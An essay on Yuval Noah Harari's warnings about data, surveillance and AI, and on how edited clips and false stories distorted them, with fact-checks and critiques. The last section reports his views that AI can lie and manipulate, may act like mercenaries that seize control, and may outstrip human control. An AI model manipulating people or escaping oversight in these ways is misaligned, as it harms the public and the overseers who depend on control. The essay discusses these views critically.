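Harari combined the surveillance and the redesign into one argument when he first spoke in Davos, on 24 January 2018. The World Economic Forum's *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018) has the recording, which runs just under half an hour. Danaylov (2018), in *Yuval Harari at the World Economic Forum*, notes that he took the main stage directly after Angela Merkel and before Emmanuel Macron.

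TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity* (2018) quotes the speech at length. Harari said that data had replaced land and machinery as the most important asset, and that if too few people held too much of it, humanity would split into species rather than classes. He warned that hacking people would lead to digital dictatorships "if we are not careful". An elite that could hack organisms could probably also engineer them, he said, and so might redesign life. He therefore wanted rules on who owns data, but he did not want to hand it all to governments, which he thought were not ready for such power. He admitted that the discussion had hardly begun.

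A speech Harari gave months before the book tour already contained both parts of the warning that people attribute to the Daily Show interview, the hacking and the elite. He used the word "hack" again at that year's TED conference, where, according to TED, he said that the enemies of liberal democracy "hack our feelings of fear and hate and vanity".

The first people to write about the Davos speech understood it well enough. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser, in *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship* (2018), found its view of the future very gloomy but possible. The Sociable, a technology news site, covered it under a jokier headline, *How to hack a human 101*. When Harari returned in 2020, the site's *Hackable humans can become godlike or fall to digital dictators* (2020) included his point that the power to hack people could also improve healthcare. However, he expected it to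 produce the worst totalitarian regime in history if it fell into the hands of a "21st Century Stalin". The WEF itself published the speech as a "blistering warning".

The Sociable made one slip. It credited these ideas to "insights from the World Economic Forum" when they were a guest's opinions. The error was harmless in a friendly article, but hostile versions of the story later relied on the same confusion.

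### How editing reversed the warning

By March 2022, the YouTube comedian JP Sears had posted a video asking whether Klaus Schwab, the WEF's founder, was the most dangerous man in the world. According to Logically Facts' *False* (2022), a fact-check of the video, Sears took his clips of Harari mainly from the 2018 Davos speech. He called Harari a "reptile" and accused him of planning to control everyone through "organism hacking".

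| Harari in Davos, 2018 | Sears's version |
|---|---|
| "We" can now hack human beings, where "we" means humanity in general | "We" means the WEF or a global elite, and the speech is a confession |
| Digital dictatorships may arise "if we are not careful" | Harari supports such a future |
| "If we don't regulate it, a tiny elite may come to control" societies and forms of life | The elite has begun "playing God" and plans to hack everyone |

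The condition in the last row, "If we don't regulate it", matters most because it makes the sentence an argument for a law. Without it, the audience hears only that a tiny elite may come to control the future, which can sound like a boast from a speaker on a stage in Davos.

Logically Facts describes Sears's cuts without transcribing them, but the exact wording is available for a similar clip posted on Instagram in November 2022. Uliana Malashenko of the fact-checking site Lead Stories examined that clip in *Video Does NOT Show Klaus Schwab And 'Elites' Planning 'New World Order'* (2022). Harari's part begins with "everybody has to wear a biometric bracelet". In the 2020 speech, which is also on Spreaker, he first asks the audience to imagine North Korea in twenty years. Without that introduction, "has to wear" sounds like an order from Harari rather than a description of life under a tyrant.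 The clip continues with "You can hack my body", but in the speech this depends on all three factors in his formula.

Whoever made the clip carelessly left in an ending that doesn't fit its portrayal of Harari as the spokesman for a small elite. In it, he complains that this elite pushes its own interests even when most people do not benefit.

Harari's style makes him easier to misquote, especially his habit of saying "we" when he means governments, companies or the human race. The Irish news site The Journal examined a viral image with his words "we just don't need the vast majority of the population". He did say this in a TED podcast interview, while comparing the present with the age of Roosevelt, Hitler and Stalin, who all needed millions of workers and soldiers. He went on to call such scenarios "dystopian" and suggested paying people to raise children and build communities. People who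 shared the image as a call for depopulation were wrong about what he wanted, but the quote would have been much harder to misuse if he had said "they" instead of "we".

### The false stories of 2023

On 19 May 2023, Harari told the journalist Pedro Pinto in Lisbon that Gutenberg's press could only copy the Bible, whereas AI "can even write a new Bible". PolitiFact quotes more of his answer, in which he said that religions have always claimed that a superhuman intelligence wrote their holy book, and that in a few years there might be religions that are "actually correct". In context, he meant that they would be correct about having a non-human author. In June the website Slay News presented this as a call by a top WEF official for AI to rewrite scripture, and Snopes quotes its phrase "globalized 'new Bible'". Harari had made a prediction. He had not called for scripture to be rewritten, and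 he was not a WEF official.

Another website, The People's Voice, made up a quotation for its headline of 25 July, in which a "Top WEF Official" said that dangerous conspiracy theorists must be eliminated. The supposed source was Harari's conversation with the AI researcher and podcaster Lex Fridman. In *'Top WEF Official' Did NOT Say That 'Dangerous Conspiracy Theorists Must Be Eliminated'* (2023), Malashenko searched the transcript and found that neither man used the word "eliminate" or mentioned the WEF. The article itself accused Harari only of wanting to ban such people from the internet, but he had not said that either. Kirmani (2023), in *Social media posts falsely label Yuval Noah Harari a WEF official*, also rated the story false.

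Harari's best answer to people who think he belongs to a plot comes from his real conversation with Fridman. He said the theory that a small cabal secretly controls the world attracts people because it is simple, lets them blame somebody else for everything bad, and promises salvation once the cabal is gone. He said Nazism was exactly this kind of theory, with Jews as the cabal. He asked those who spread such ideas whether they wanted to spend their lives spreading hate or work on something more constructive.

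Harari warns about a "tiny elite", but his view differs from the conspiracy theory, in which a secret, united cabal already controls everything. His elites are companies and governments that anyone can name. They compete with one another, and he thinks regulation can still stop them from gaining such control. When an editor cuts the conditions he attaches to his warnings, most of that difference disappears, which is probably why his speeches have been so useful to people who believe in the cabal.

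The clip about drugs and video games, which circulated on Instagram that November, contains more of what Harari said. In *Video Does NOT Show 'Lead Advisor To The World Economic Forum'* (2023), Malashenko traced it to a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in March 2015. Harari wondered what to do with "all these useless people", and his best guess was "a combination of drugs and computer games". He also said that he had no solution and that this was "just a wild guess", but the clip left that out. The post claimed that he was the WEF's "lead adviser" and was revealing its plans.

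The full exchange shows that Harari was not planning anything, but he did call the people in question "basically meaningless, worthless", without the qualification he later added in Davos.

Nearly all these stories falsely call Harari a WEF adviser. AAP FactCheck reports that a WEF spokesman told USA Today in June 2023 that Harari was neither an adviser nor an employee. Slay News had offered no evidence except a link to his biography on the WEF's website. A spokesperson had told Reuters in December 2022 that such a page "simply means he attended one of our events". This understates the connection a little, because Harari gave keynote speeches in 2018 and 2020 and the WEF has published articles by him. But Malashenko did not find his name on any of the WEF's governing bodies.

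### Criticism of what Harari did say

In September 2018 a reporter followed Harari around Silicon Valley for a profile in the New York Times (2018). Reed Hastings, the head of Netflix, gave a dinner for him, and the leaders of X, the secretive research division of Google's parent company, invited him to speak. Harari wondered whether executives liked his message because it did not threaten them. He thought that anyone "so much coddled by the elites" must not want to frighten them, and he worried about becoming their "intellectual entertainment". Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, found his popularity "insane" because Harari's ideas undermine the advertising model these companies depend on.

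Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for Harari has lasted. The Atlantic (2024) described him as "revered" there, and in November 2026 Microsoft's magazine The Humanist Review published *On the Eve of Abundance*, a conversation between him and the technologist Mustafa Suleyman.

An essay in the left-wing journal *New Politics* explains Harari's popularity more harshly, calling him an "intellectual lackey" whose criticism of the rich is always mild. Its best example is from *21 Lessons*, where he hopes that Facebook will adopt "a more offline-friendly tax policy" and remain profitable. The essay also quotes the *New Yorker* writer Ian Parker, who suggested that executives would rather look gravely at the distant future than rewrite their privacy policies. That explanation of the dinners seems right to me, but it does not show that the warning is false. "Lackey" goes too far for someone who told the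 powerful in Davos that neither companies nor governments should be trusted with everybody's data.

New Politics also objects that Harari says nobody can predict the future but fills his books with sentences about what "will" happen. The essay argues that either these are speculation or he is claiming to be an oracle. But a possibility can be worth preparing for even if nobody knows how likely it is. Harari took this position at the Carnegie Council, where he ended his talk by saying that he had outlined possibilities, "not forecasts". In the discussion afterwards, however, he said that AI would fundamentally change the job market, and called this "a prediction I'm willing to stand behind". Readers can't always tell whether he is making a prediction or describing a possibility.

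Religious and conservative critics object that Harari's picture of human beings makes people easier to abuse. Salvo's *Technocrats & Misanthropes* complains that he treats biblical ethics as mythology, including the command to love the stranger, the widow and the orphan. Aaron Kheriaty, in an essay summarised by ephektikoi in *Crosspost*, finds a "dangerously reductionist view of human nature" behind the technologies of control. Together these points make a serious argument, because if people are only hackable animals and their rights are only a story, it is hard to explain why hacking them would be wrong.

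Harari gives great weight to suffering, and a prisoner in a North Korean camp suffers whether or not she has a soul. This helps explain why manipulation that causes suffering is wrong, but not what would be wrong with manipulation that people enjoy. Believers in human dignity can explain that more easily. Harari told the New York Times that readers of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a painless dictatorship, are "hard-pressed to explain what's wrong with it".

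Salvo weakens its case by including the misquotations. It counts Harari among the WEF's "ring leaders" and treats his remark about the "vast majority of the population" as a wish for fewer people.

### From the owners of AI to AI itself

While these stories circulated, Harari was changing the warning. In a speech released in May 2023, he said that nobody needs to put chips in people's brains to control them, because an AI that masters language can manipulate them with words, as prophets and politicians always have. Kulkarni (2023) found social media users presenting this warning as a plan by Schwab's adviser, although Harari's point was that AI might manipulate people without a human directing it.

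He developed the idea in Davos in January 2026. In the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he calls AI an agent rather than a tool, and compares it to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, and can also invent new knives. He says AI can "lie and manipulate", and he expects it to take over laws, books and many religions because they consist of words. He had suggested something like this in 2017, when he told a questioner at the Carnegie Council that authority might eventually pass "even from the elite to the algorithms", and by 2026 it had become his main argument.

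The new version doesn't involve the bracelet, so it fits the persuasion experiments better than his 2020 formula did. But in those experiments, researchers chose the position and told the model to argue for it. The results are evidence of what the owners of AI could do with it, and we can learn little from them about whether an AI would manipulate people for its own purposes.

Harari still talks about who owns AI. In the same speech he compared AIs to immigrants who take jobs, change the culture and are probably loyal to a company or government in the United States or China. Later in the session he compared them to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries who were hired by a king of the Britons to fight his enemies and then took the country for themselves. This second danger is different because the mercenaries had stopped working for anyone else. The practical question he put to leaders was whether to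 recognise AIs as legal persons. Refusing would make it harder for an AI to own property or run a business in its own name, but it would not stop a company from using one to manipulate its customers.

He continued to discuss both dangers for the rest of the year. Jiménez Barca's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026) reports his examples of an armed drone that chooses which building to hit and an AI weapon that invents another weapon. At Oxford, according to InternetUA's *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ* (2026), he said that if people identify with their thoughts and machines produce those thoughts, the machines control the people. But *Ко se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), an interview in the Slovenian weekly Mladina, presents him as explaining why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots.

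In London on 5 October, Harari said that humans were "still in control", but that after a few wrong decisions they might not be for long. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) gives his reasoning that neither history nor evolution offers a case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. That is too sweeping, because some fungi, which have no brain, can make an ant climb to a place that suits the fungus. But such control took a very long time to evolve, so it gives people little reason to think they could control a superior AI. Harari wanted people to use existing systems in areas such as medicine and transport and to stop racing towards superintelligence, but he did not call for an end to AI development.
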